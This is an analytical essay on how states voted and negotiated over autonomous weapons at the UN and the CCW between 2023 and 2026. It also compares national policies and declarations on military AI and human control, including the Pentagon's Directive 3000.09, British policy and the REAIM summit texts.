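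Russia has been the most consistent opponent. According to the United Nations' verbatim record for 2023, Russia's delegate announced votes against the draft resolution as a whole and against four of its paragraphs. A year later, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) listed ten paragraphs Russia had opposed. In both years, Russia said it objected because the resolutions undermine the CCW's expert group. That objection alone would leave room for a treaty negotiated in Geneva, but Russia has also rejected calls to negotiate a new treaty in any forum.

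### Votes beside positions

States' votes match their declared positions poorly. *The Political Landscape* listed 12 states as opponents of a binding treaty in April 2025. In that December's plenary vote, five of them voted no (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and Poland abstained. The other six (Australia, Estonia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) were not listed as voting no or abstaining, so they almost certainly voted for the resolution or stayed away. Burundi cast the only other no vote, although it belongs to the African Group, which called for treaty negotiations in 2018.

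India's position explains part of this. India has called a binding instrument "premature" and worries that one would widen the "technology gap" between states. A government with that view can consistently vote for more talks, especially if it expects to be better armed by the time they end. India's vote has come closer to the majority's, but there is no sign that India has moved toward the majority's view of a treaty.

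RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), relaying reporting by The Guardian, lists Britain, South Korea, France, Germany, Japan and Türkiye among the states that wanted a non-binding agreement in November 2026. Some delegates thought existing IHL was sufficient. Britain had by then backed opening negotiations, so its position was roughly that states should negotiate but not bind themselves. Türkiye told the First Committee in 2022 that AWS without meaningful human control conflict with IHL, a view many treaty campaigners share, yet it abstained in 2023 and 2025.

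Israel opposes a treaty because it says AWS have "operational advantages" and existing law already governs them adequately. The United States makes the fullest argument. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument (summarised in Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also said that nobody had established that AWS are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians.

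Most weapons treaties do create separate regimes, binding some states and leaving others free, but this is less convincing as an objection because a non-binding text leaves every state free. The argument about speed is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with a five-year timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

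### China's abstentions

China's position is the hardest of the eight to classify. It abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but it is the only one of the eight to say it wants a binding treaty. The Future of Life Institute's guide quotes China as hoping that, once states agree on a definition of AWS, the CCW parties will "negotiate a legally binding instrument to limit and regulate fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". China has also called a treaty framework "the appropriate means". According to RBC-Ukraine, in November 2026 China was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were ready to support one.

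Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, reads this as calculated ambiguity. She told AFP, in a story Excélsior ran as *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* (2026), that China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". The phrase sets no date or test, so China can decide for itself whether the conditions have been met.

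China's stated condition for supporting a treaty concerns how it defines the weapons. In Geneva, China has insisted on keeping the word "lethal", and its formula adds "fully autonomous". A treaty that covered only weapons that are both lethal and fully autonomous could leave out systems that attack radars, and perhaps any system with a human supervisor, even a nominal one. China might sign such a treaty and keep most of what it is building.

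China's abstentions have at least three possible explanations. China may prefer to do this work at the CCW in Geneva rather than in New York. It may want to stand apart from the United States and Russia without committing itself. Or it may be taking advantage of their opposition, since offering to join a treaty carries no risk while others are certain to block it. A preference for Geneva would explain why China neither voted against nor abstained on the 2025 military-AI resolution, which provided for informal exchanges there and passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. But the second explanation also fits, because exchanges of views commit nobody. The voting record cannot settle which explanation is right. Better evidence would come if Washington and Moscow dropped their objections and China had to say whether the conditions for a treaty were now ripe.

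### How much a yes vote is worth

Some of SIPRI's interviewees distrusted Assembly resolutions because they thought a majority vote could give a false impression of global consensus. Others took the large majorities as proof that a handful of states in the CCW are blocking a treaty that most states want. Both views are partly right, but they use the votes to support different claims.

The votes are good evidence that the states voting no are isolated. In October 2026 the United States voted with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia against 163 states that included most of its allies. The effect of this isolation is uncertain. It may have contributed to India's dropping its no vote after 2023, but it did not stop the United States or Israel from joining the states that voted no. None of the eight states co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, which Austria tabled with 30 other states, and no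 major military power was among the sponsors.

The votes are weak evidence that a state would accept limits on its own weapons, because the General Assembly has asked so little of its members that many have hardly had to take a position. In 2024, 166 states voted to hold consultations in New York, which 96 states later attended.

Campaigners' counts for 2026 allow a rough comparison with the 163 yes votes in October. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states that support a binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states willing to move to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Campaigners have an interest in high numbers, so the real figures are unlikely to be much higher. Group statements can also inflate a count. In 2019 Indonesia called for new rules on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement's 125 states,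 although India, a member, opposes a treaty.

The number of states that favour a treaty in principle has barely moved. Automated Decision Research, a group that tracks national positions, had counted 129 by April 2025, with 12 opposed and 54 undecided. The number ready to start negotiating has grown faster. In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that they were prepared to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later the figure was 76. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the increase is fairly clear.

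Votes on nuclear weapons suggest that a resolution gets less support when it asks more of states. On the same day in December 2025 that the Assembly adopted its AWS resolution by 164 votes to 6, it called on all states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. At the time, 95 states had signed the treaty and 74 were parties to it, so at least 45 of the governments that voted for the call were not yet parties themselves. An AWS resolution that urged states to sign a treaty would probably lose some of its 164 supporters too, and Britain, South Korea and India would be among the first to watch.

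A government can also act in opposite ways in the two forums within weeks. The United States and Russia voted no in New York on 29 October 2026, but on 21 November, in Geneva, both let through the decision to extend the CCW talks to 2028. By the definitions above, that was formal, passive support, and it was the only decision in those weeks that either state could have stopped. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the decision contained no commitment to binding rules.

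## How does the consensus rule give a single state power over the text?

Any one party to the CCW can block a decision that the other 127 want, but states seldom do. Russia and the United States did not block either of the main decisions of 2026, the expert group's report in September and the review conference's mandate in November, but they shaped both by making clear beforehand what they would not accept.

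### From draft to adoption

The chair establishes consensus by asking whether any delegation objects and, if none does, bringing down the gavel. The GGE works the same way. Its 2022 mandate required it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus" (United Nations, 2022). A state can therefore use its veto at least three times: when the parties set the group's mandate, when the group adopts its report, and when the parties decide what to do with the report.

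A text goes through four steps:

1. Draft: the chair writes a text from the proposals that delegations have made. The documents that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists for the GGE's last year include two versions of the rolling text, two drafts of the final report and further suggestions from the chair.
2. Objection: delegations comment paragraph by paragraph. Twenty of them may praise a paragraph, but one that cannot accept it matters more.
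3. Rewording or deletion: the chair looks for wording that the objector can accept and the paragraph's supporters still want. If there is none, the paragraph goes.
4. Adoption: the group adopts the whole text at once. Nothing is final until then, so a state can hold up a paragraph it likes in order to change one it dislikes. States that let a text through may also put on record how they interpret it.

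In September 2026 the group lost a paragraph in this way. It dealt with manufacturing, among other things, and had been through many versions. A speech-recognition transcript from the United Nations (2026) records the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explaining that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" risked making existing obligations look optional. He took the paragraph out and suggested that it might return in later negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss, but none threatened to block the text over it.

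A state can use its veto to keep words out of the text much more easily than to get them in. Armenia, which has the same veto as the United States, wanted the report to cover transfers of autonomous weapons to other countries. It could have held up the report until it got its way, but a small state that did so would probably have angered all the others. Armenia settled for hoping that later work would take up the subject.

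The same procedure produced the GGE's 11 guiding principles of 2019, which are short and general. At the 2021 review conference, the parties could agree only to recognise those principles again and send the subject back to the experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German news report.

### The expert group's last week

The GGE met for the last time under its old mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Opening the session, in den Bosch told delegates that the time available had "effectively run its course", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. A deadline puts the most pressure on the states that most want a result, because they lose most if the talks fail.

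On the Thursday morning he circulated a revised draft, and fifteen delegations gave their first reactions before lunch. South Korea, Canada and France were ready to accept the text as it stood, and most of the others were close to accepting it. Belgium's delegate said that "the only way to build from here is up". Switzerland called the text "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

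Russia and the United States spoke last, and both were complimentary but wanted changes. Russia's delegate said several points still needed work and that his delegation had not had time to study the new wording. The American delegate said the remaining work was mainly technical, since the text had to state the law correctly and make plain which parts were not law. This is a reasonable request from a lawyer, especially when states belong to different treaties, but it is also an effective way to remove anything new, because new safeguards are by definition not yet law.

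Two diplomatic sources cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. The United States had formally approached at least six governments for support, which one diplomat took as a sign that it wanted a deal. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

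By Friday evening the group had adopted a shorter text. Friday was the last day of the mandate, so in den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and delegates resumed at 7.30 p.m. to finish. Switzerland accepted less than it had presented as its minimum. In a United Nations transcript from the following week, its delegate regrets that the group could not keep some elements Switzerland considered central, but still calls the report "a positive development". Switzerland had said on Thursday that it could probably accept the draft, which left it in a poor position to hold out on Friday. The demands that still needed an answer came from states that had not yet committed themselves.

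### Cuts and survivors

According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation, the United States and Russia forced out the wording on predictability, reliability and ethics, as well as a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. The table compares earlier drafts with the adopted report, using this account, Human Rights Watch's list of cuts and delegates' comments on the result.

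| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator | Kept, with clarifications |
| Role of humans | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", tied to compliance with the law |
| Technical qualities | Predictable, reliable, explainable, traceable | Cut, but users must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
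| Review by humans of targets that AI selects | Required | Cut |
| Ethics | Mentioned | Cut |
| Responsibility and accountability | Covered | Kept |

The requirement for human review may have been the most serious cut, depending on what "review" meant. If a person had to approve each target before an attack, the rule would have come close to a ban on AWS, which by definition attack without further human intervention. If commanders only had to check a list of target types before a mission, it would have been a fairly modest rule that many armies could probably already follow.

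The technical qualities were cut from the draft late. On Wednesday, Mexico welcomed the appearance of "predictability, explainability and traceability" in the draft, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). On Thursday, Armenia still found safeguards on reliability in the text, and in den Bosch defended a paragraph whose terms some delegations did not regard as agreed concepts in IHL. That was almost certainly the paragraph with the technical qualities. All that remains of it is the milder requirement that people be able to understand what the weapon will do. It is much harder to judge whether a commander understands a weapon well enough than it is for an engineer to test whether the weapon is reliable.

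The text kept human control, but in weaker wording than its supporters had wanted. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in 2025. Britain, Germany, Australia and Brazil were among its supporters, and Austria and Belgium wanted stronger wording. The American delegate argued that the term was new and that IHL did not require it. Shortly before adoption, the Turkish delegate spoke of "control and human judgement", and the following week the chair, Robert in den Bosch, and the American delegate used the same phrase and tied it to obeying the law. "Context-appropriate" seems to have gone, and "human" now describes only the judgement, so an army could try to argue that software may exercise some of the control. France and Italy read the report as keeping humans in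 control, though Italy's delegate added that humans might exercise it "directly or indirectly".

Those who wanted a narrower text lost some arguments too. Just before adoption, in den Bosch said for the record that the group had considered but not adopted a definition of AWS based on a system's purpose or main function. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the test is what a system "is capable of" doing. Under a test based on purpose, a manufacturer could have escaped the rules by calling an autonomous drone a reconnaissance aircraft. He also explained an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets", which excludes a weapon sent after a particular formation that soldiers have picked out themselves.

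### Ten lawyers each

The United States and Russia each had about ten legal experts at the talks, according to IANS. The size of a delegation matters more under consensus than in a vote, because one delegate can cast a vote, but objecting to a paragraph takes people who can see how a clause would change their country's obligations, suggest other wording and stay for the night session. That Thursday, delegates received a new draft in the morning, reacted to it at 12.30, started going through it in the afternoon and attended an informal meeting in the evening on the paragraphs about human control. A delegation of one or two people could hardly have kept up.

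In den Bosch rewrote several paragraphs on legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would break the law, because states have different legal obligations. Parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, must carry out such reviews, but the United States, Türkiye, India and Israel are not parties. Türkiye then put on record its own reading that "must" in the report refers only to obligations a state already has, and that the phrase "control and human judgement" sets no new legal standard.

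Türkiye joined consensus on that understanding, and its delegate repeated that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. This was the weakest form of passive support, because Türkiye let the report through while denying that it changed anything. If states ever treated the report as evidence of customary law, the statement would also help Türkiye argue that it had never accepted the report as such.

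### The November mandate

The GGE recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and "decide by consensus" what the group should do next. The conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November.

Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on an instrument to prohibit or restrict AWS. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a summary of Reuters reporting, they wanted the instrument to be legally binding, and about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The Stop Killer Robots coalition had set a tighter deadline, saying in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments, that one year of negotiations would be enough.

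The United States had proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions", as its delegate had said in September. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. During the conference, advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A separate procedural dispute prevented the conference from reviewing how well states were implementing the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted the missed review at a time of growing conflict.

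The dispute over AWS was partly about one verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference's president told reporters some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. In diplomatic usage, a state that negotiates has accepted that it is bargaining over commitments, whereas a state that "develops" a text can say that it is still thinking. The American delegate had spoken in September of what the group would need "to develop an instrument", so there was probably never much risk that the United States would veto the final wording.

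The group now has two years and may still recommend a binding protocol. Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed". But Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns on international law, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The mandate is firmer than the one from the 2021 review conference, which gave the group ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, as Human Rights Watch reported at the time. The parties moved from "measures" to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and to an instrument in 2026. Each step took two to three years, and none settled whether the result would be binding.

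### Britain, France, Germany and China

News reports disagree about these four governments, mostly because they merge the questions of whether to negotiate and whether the result should be binding. One report could therefore describe Britain and France as backing negotiations, while another could describe them, along with Germany, as wanting a non-binding agreement.

France and Germany had been willing to negotiate for more than a year. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper on behalf of 44 delegations, including France and Germany. The group had declared that September that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations on an instrument", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. "An instrument" may or may not be binding. In September 2026 France's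 delegate said that the new mandate could be one for negotiations, but that France would work towards whatever could get consensus.

Britain was more cautious. In its September 2026 statement, it asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and did not mention negotiations, but by November it was backing them. China welcomed the report in September and wanted a "mutually acceptable" next mandate, which it expected the parties to agree by consensus. That position is compatible with almost any outcome. Reports in November that China was ready to support a new protocol fit its long-standing conditional position, but it seems to have made little effort to get one.

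### Why consensus and a majority vote select different results

The options before the review conference can be put in order, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. No mandate, which would end the group's work.
2. More discussion, without an instrument as the goal.
3. Five years of expert work on a non-binding instrument.
4. Two years to develop an instrument whose legal status stays open.
5. Formal negotiations on an instrument whose legal status stays open.
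6. Formal negotiations on a binding protocol, with a one-year limit.

The table shows what the main groups asked for and the strongest mandate each would probably have let through.

| Group | Asked for | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | More discussion | Two years to develop an instrument |
| United States | Five years on a non-binding instrument | Two years to develop an instrument |
| India | More discussion, with plenty of time | Two years to develop an instrument, perhaps more |
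| Britain and France | Formal negotiations, status open | Formal negotiations, perhaps on a binding protocol |
| The seven sponsors and their supporters | A binding protocol | A binding protocol |

The last column is a judgement. Russia, the United States and India did not block the two-year mandate, so all three could accept it. It is less certain whether they would have blocked formal negotiations, because the president did not say which delegations had refused the word "negotiate". Russia and the United States are the most likely to have done so.

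Under consensus, the strongest mandate that can pass is the most that the least willing state will accept, however many states want more. Here that is two years to develop an instrument. If 30 more governments had backed a treaty that week, the result would have been the same.

The outcome of a majority vote depends on the state in the middle. If all 128 parties had voted, 65 would have been a majority. Human Rights Watch had counted 70 parties ready to negotiate, so a proposal to open formal negotiations would probably have passed. A binding protocol might have passed as well, since about 100 countries wanted binding rules. But the 70 include France and Germany, and reports suggest that both would have accepted something weaker. If six of the 70 had not supported a binding text, it would have been one vote short.

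The example also shows that one state's veto matters less when several states hold similar positions. If Russia alone had changed its mind, the United States would still have refused to go further, and the mandate would have been much the same. Winning over a single major power therefore achieves little in the CCW unless the others change their positions too.

The states that wanted a treaty also had a veto, and it probably affected the result. Switzerland had said that simply renewing the old mandate would not match the urgency of the issue. Panama doubted the value of keeping a group that repeated ten years of discussion, and proposed cutting its meetings to no more than five days if the mandate stayed the same. These states could threaten to take the subject to another forum, and Russia had said that discussing it anywhere else would be "counterproductive". This may be why the United States,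 which had asked for five years and a non-binding result, accepted two years and left the form of the result open. AP described consensus deals as likely to rest on the "lowest common denominator". The November result was somewhat better than that, if the phrase means what the least willing state had asked for.

Outsiders can't easily tell what a state would actually refuse, because consensus gives every delegation a reason to overstate what it cannot accept. The only sure test is to insist on the disputed wording and risk losing the whole text, and nobody did that in September. If Switzerland and others had insisted on Thursday's draft, Russia and the United States might have given way, or there might have been no report at all.

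### What silence bought, and what it cost

Both decisions passed only because Russia and the United States passively supported them. As a result, every major military power in the CCW accepted a common definition of AWS, which the American delegate said had "long eluded" the group. Future negotiators, in Geneva or elsewhere, can start from a definition that China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States did not block.

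The draft lost content in September so that states could reach consensus. Because the text is non-binding, this did not immediately reduce anyone's protection on the battlefield, but it left treaty supporters with a weaker starting point. In a working paper written before the session, the ICRC (2026) had asked delegations to keep the draft's elements and warned above all against weakening the definition. Delegations followed that advice on the definition but not on much of the rest. Human Rights Watch still judged the adopted report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and France has already listed subjects that the experts should come back to, such as legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission. The states that objected to these subjects in September will be able to object again.

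In November, states gave up legal force to reach consensus. This was probably the greater loss, because it postponed the decision that matters most to treaty supporters. By the end of 2028, armies will have had two more years to buy and use these weapons, so any rule will have to reverse more purchases and established practices.

### Obstruction or inclusion?

Critics have long said that the rule lets a few states obstruct everyone else. After the 2021 conference, Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing a majority from opening negotiations. According to Stern, Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, regretted that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block change. The complaint carries more weight because governments made it as well as campaigners. Austria's account of September 2026 also supports it, describing how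 "a few delegations" introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, after three years of work.

Supporters of the rule reply that it keeps the main powers in the talks. India values the CCW for bringing "major military powers alongside a wider membership", and Japan and South Korea made similar points in September. But all three might be expected to favour a forum in which nobody can outvote them. South Africa's position is stronger evidence, because it wanted a clear negotiating mandate and still warned against moving the talks out of the convention, on the grounds that separate forums could deepen divisions.

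The reply is right about participation. Russia and the United States sent lawyers and argued over wording, which they would hardly have done for a text they could ignore, and the new definition is partly a result of that work. But taking part has not brought either state closer to accepting a binding rule. Russia's delegate described his government's position as "unchanged", and the American position hardened during the talks. Keeping such states in the talks makes sense if the aim is a text that they help write and may follow, but so far it has not led them to sign a treaty.

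The convention does offer a way around part of the veto. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the others for their views. If a majority agree, he must call a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in August if the parties could not agree on a mandate, and counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate, one more than necessary. Panama's delegate drew attention to the article in September, and said that a joint working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had mentioned it too. But some of the 66 might not be ready to negotiate over Russian and American objections, and with so thin a margin, a few hesitant governments could sink the attempt. The same article requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the way that states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus in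 1980. Treaty supporters could therefore start negotiations without Russia's agreement, but would arguably still need it to adopt the protocol.

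## What does informal support contribute?

The United States has voted against resolutions on AWS in New York and helped strip safeguards from the text in Geneva. Yet it was the first country to publish a detailed policy on these weapons, and it drafted a declaration on military AI that more than 50 governments have endorsed. Such support is informal because governments give it outside any vote or treaty. If it works, it can influence armies that no treaty binds. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, partly because the Pentagon publishes more of its rules than most other pivotal militaries.

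### The Pentagon's directive

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012, a year before states agreed to hold talks in Geneva. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person switches it on, can "select and engage targets" with no more input from its operator. The directive aimed to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful.

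The directive requires weapons to leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Within the department, a new AWS also needs the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. In the latest published version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), these are two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

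Many weapons are exempt from this review. A ship's close-in gun, for example, needs no approval if a person supervises it and it fires only at objects such as incoming missiles. Supervised AWS that protect drones or uncrewed boats from other machines are also exempt. Senior officials can waive the review for the remaining weapons "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not cover mines or cyber operations.

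The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each target. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He said that month's update was "not a major policy change".

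Human Rights Watch (2023) found both gains and losses between the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Pentagon's directive. The 2023 version requires a weapon to keep to the geographic area its commander intended, as well as the time. It also requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms or targets change substantially. However, its tests need only give "sufficient confidence" that weapons are robust, whereas the 2012 procedures were meant to "ensure" it. The new version also dropped several references to "control", a word American diplomats had repeatedly objected to in Geneva. A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement.

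It is much harder to show that the directive has stopped anything. In 2019 a department spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The Congressional Research Service explained that the United States was not known to be developing lethal AWS. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. The armed services may have avoided designs that would need a review, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted. There is not enough public information to tell which.

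### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, during the Geneva expert group's last week. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, so it does not show on its own which safeguards would be removed.

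The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post investigation. There seems to have been no announcement since.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might provoke such an accident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. These risks give Washington a reason to keep its safeguards even if no treaty ever requires them, but Washington decides how much weight to give that reason, and other governments cannot hold it to its decision.

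Other guidance has already changed. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a new edition of the US military's targeting doctrine, which officials approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Taken literally, that promise is stricter than the directive's.

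The Pentagon is also reorganising to buy and field uncrewed systems faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems should begin work by 1 October 2027. Many of these systems may be remotely piloted, so the command is not proof of a move to AWS. Still, the memo is dated nine days after states in Geneva agreed to extend their talks by two years.

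### Britain's version

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance.

The British and American rules may allow much the same weapons in practice. Britain's sounds firmer because it treats some weapons as unacceptable in principle, while the American directive bans none. But if a crew gave a drone a search area, a time limit and a list of permitted vehicle types, then let it attack without further approval, the crew could argue that they had met both standards.

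### The American declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, according to Steene and Jenks's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). It had 45 less than two weeks later, as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, and 54 by March 2024, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

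Governments that endorse the declaration accept ten measures. They should review whether their military AI is lawful, have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", test systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry this out. The declaration creates no legal obligations and bans no weapon. It does not define "high-consequence", and under it AI need only be transparent to a government's own defence staff, so outsiders have little information for checking whether governments comply.

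Steene and Jenks both advised the Pentagon, and Steene had worked on the declaration, so their commentary is useful mainly for showing where its measures came from. They give the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight the declaration requires. The measure on bias comes from the Pentagon's own ethical principles and closely resembles one that NATO had already adopted, so NATO members that endorsed it were promising little new. The declaration could be more useful as a model for governments without a policy on military AI.

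In November 2023, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed Britain, South Korea and Türkiye among its endorsers, but not China, India, Israel or Russia. When the endorsers first met, in March 2024, they planned three working groups, with Austria among the chairs. Austria also leads the push for a treaty, so it evidently saw the declaration as compatible with one.

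### Three summits

The REAIM summits produced a declaration each time. The table adds the American text for comparison.

| Text | Endorsers | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes, as its author | No | No |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Not on the guest list |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | Not on the guest list |
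| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No | No |

The reported number of states signing the 2026 text rose after the summit. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed it there, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story in Dawn. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, counted 40 later that month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) eventually listed 45. The Spanish list includes Britain, France, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not India or Israel.

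The 2026 text has 20 principles. Governments affirm that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI, and they encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They would share information on how they oversee such weapons, but only "where consistent with national security". The earlier summits had asked for less, and the organisers wanted the third summit to concentrate on putting principles into practice. Fewer states signed, although that may have had little to do with the content. Waldersee (2026) reported from the summit in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate.

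The U.S. record in the table shows how easily informal support can lapse. Washington endorsed the first two summit texts under President Biden and declined the third under President Trump, without having to withdraw from anything or explain itself to a treaty body. By contrast, a party leaving the CCW has to give a year's notice. RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit.

### What the leaders said

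The United States and China have made one joint written statement on human control, which concerns nuclear weapons. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States, Britain and France had promised to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans. He invited China and Russia to do the same. That September, China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, mainly because of its passage on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security.

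Two months later, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. China may have accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul passage because the Lima statement covered only the decision itself, while the Seoul passage covered the actions that inform and carry out the decision. Software that warned a president of incoming missiles, for example, would have fallen under the Seoul passage but perhaps not the Lima statement.

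In June 2026 Trump rescinded part of the American policy behind the Lima statement. His order revoked National Security Memorandum 25 and "associated guidance". The Biden administration's framework of October 2024, which accompanied the memorandum, had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from the steps that inform and execute a president's nuclear decisions. Congress wrote a similar principle into the defence act of December 2024, which a president cannot revoke by memorandum, and the June order does not show that Washington now wants AI to launch nuclear weapons.

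In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

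Bessent's version would be the most important of the three if China confirmed it, but for now it is one government's account of a conversation. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving each shot to switching a weapon on, and diplomats in Geneva have argued for a decade about what counts as involvement.

### Wording that travels

Diplomats can reuse language from informal texts in formal ones, and some wording in the Geneva drafts probably came about this way. The directive's 2012 phrase "select and engage targets" closely resembles the expert group's December 2025 definition, a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Similar definitions had circulated widely by then, so the directive was probably not the only source. The draft's limits on the duration and area of an operation also resemble the American rule on time and geography. Britain's term "context-appropriate"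 appears in the same draft, next to "human judgement and control", and Britain backed the phrase in Geneva in 2025.

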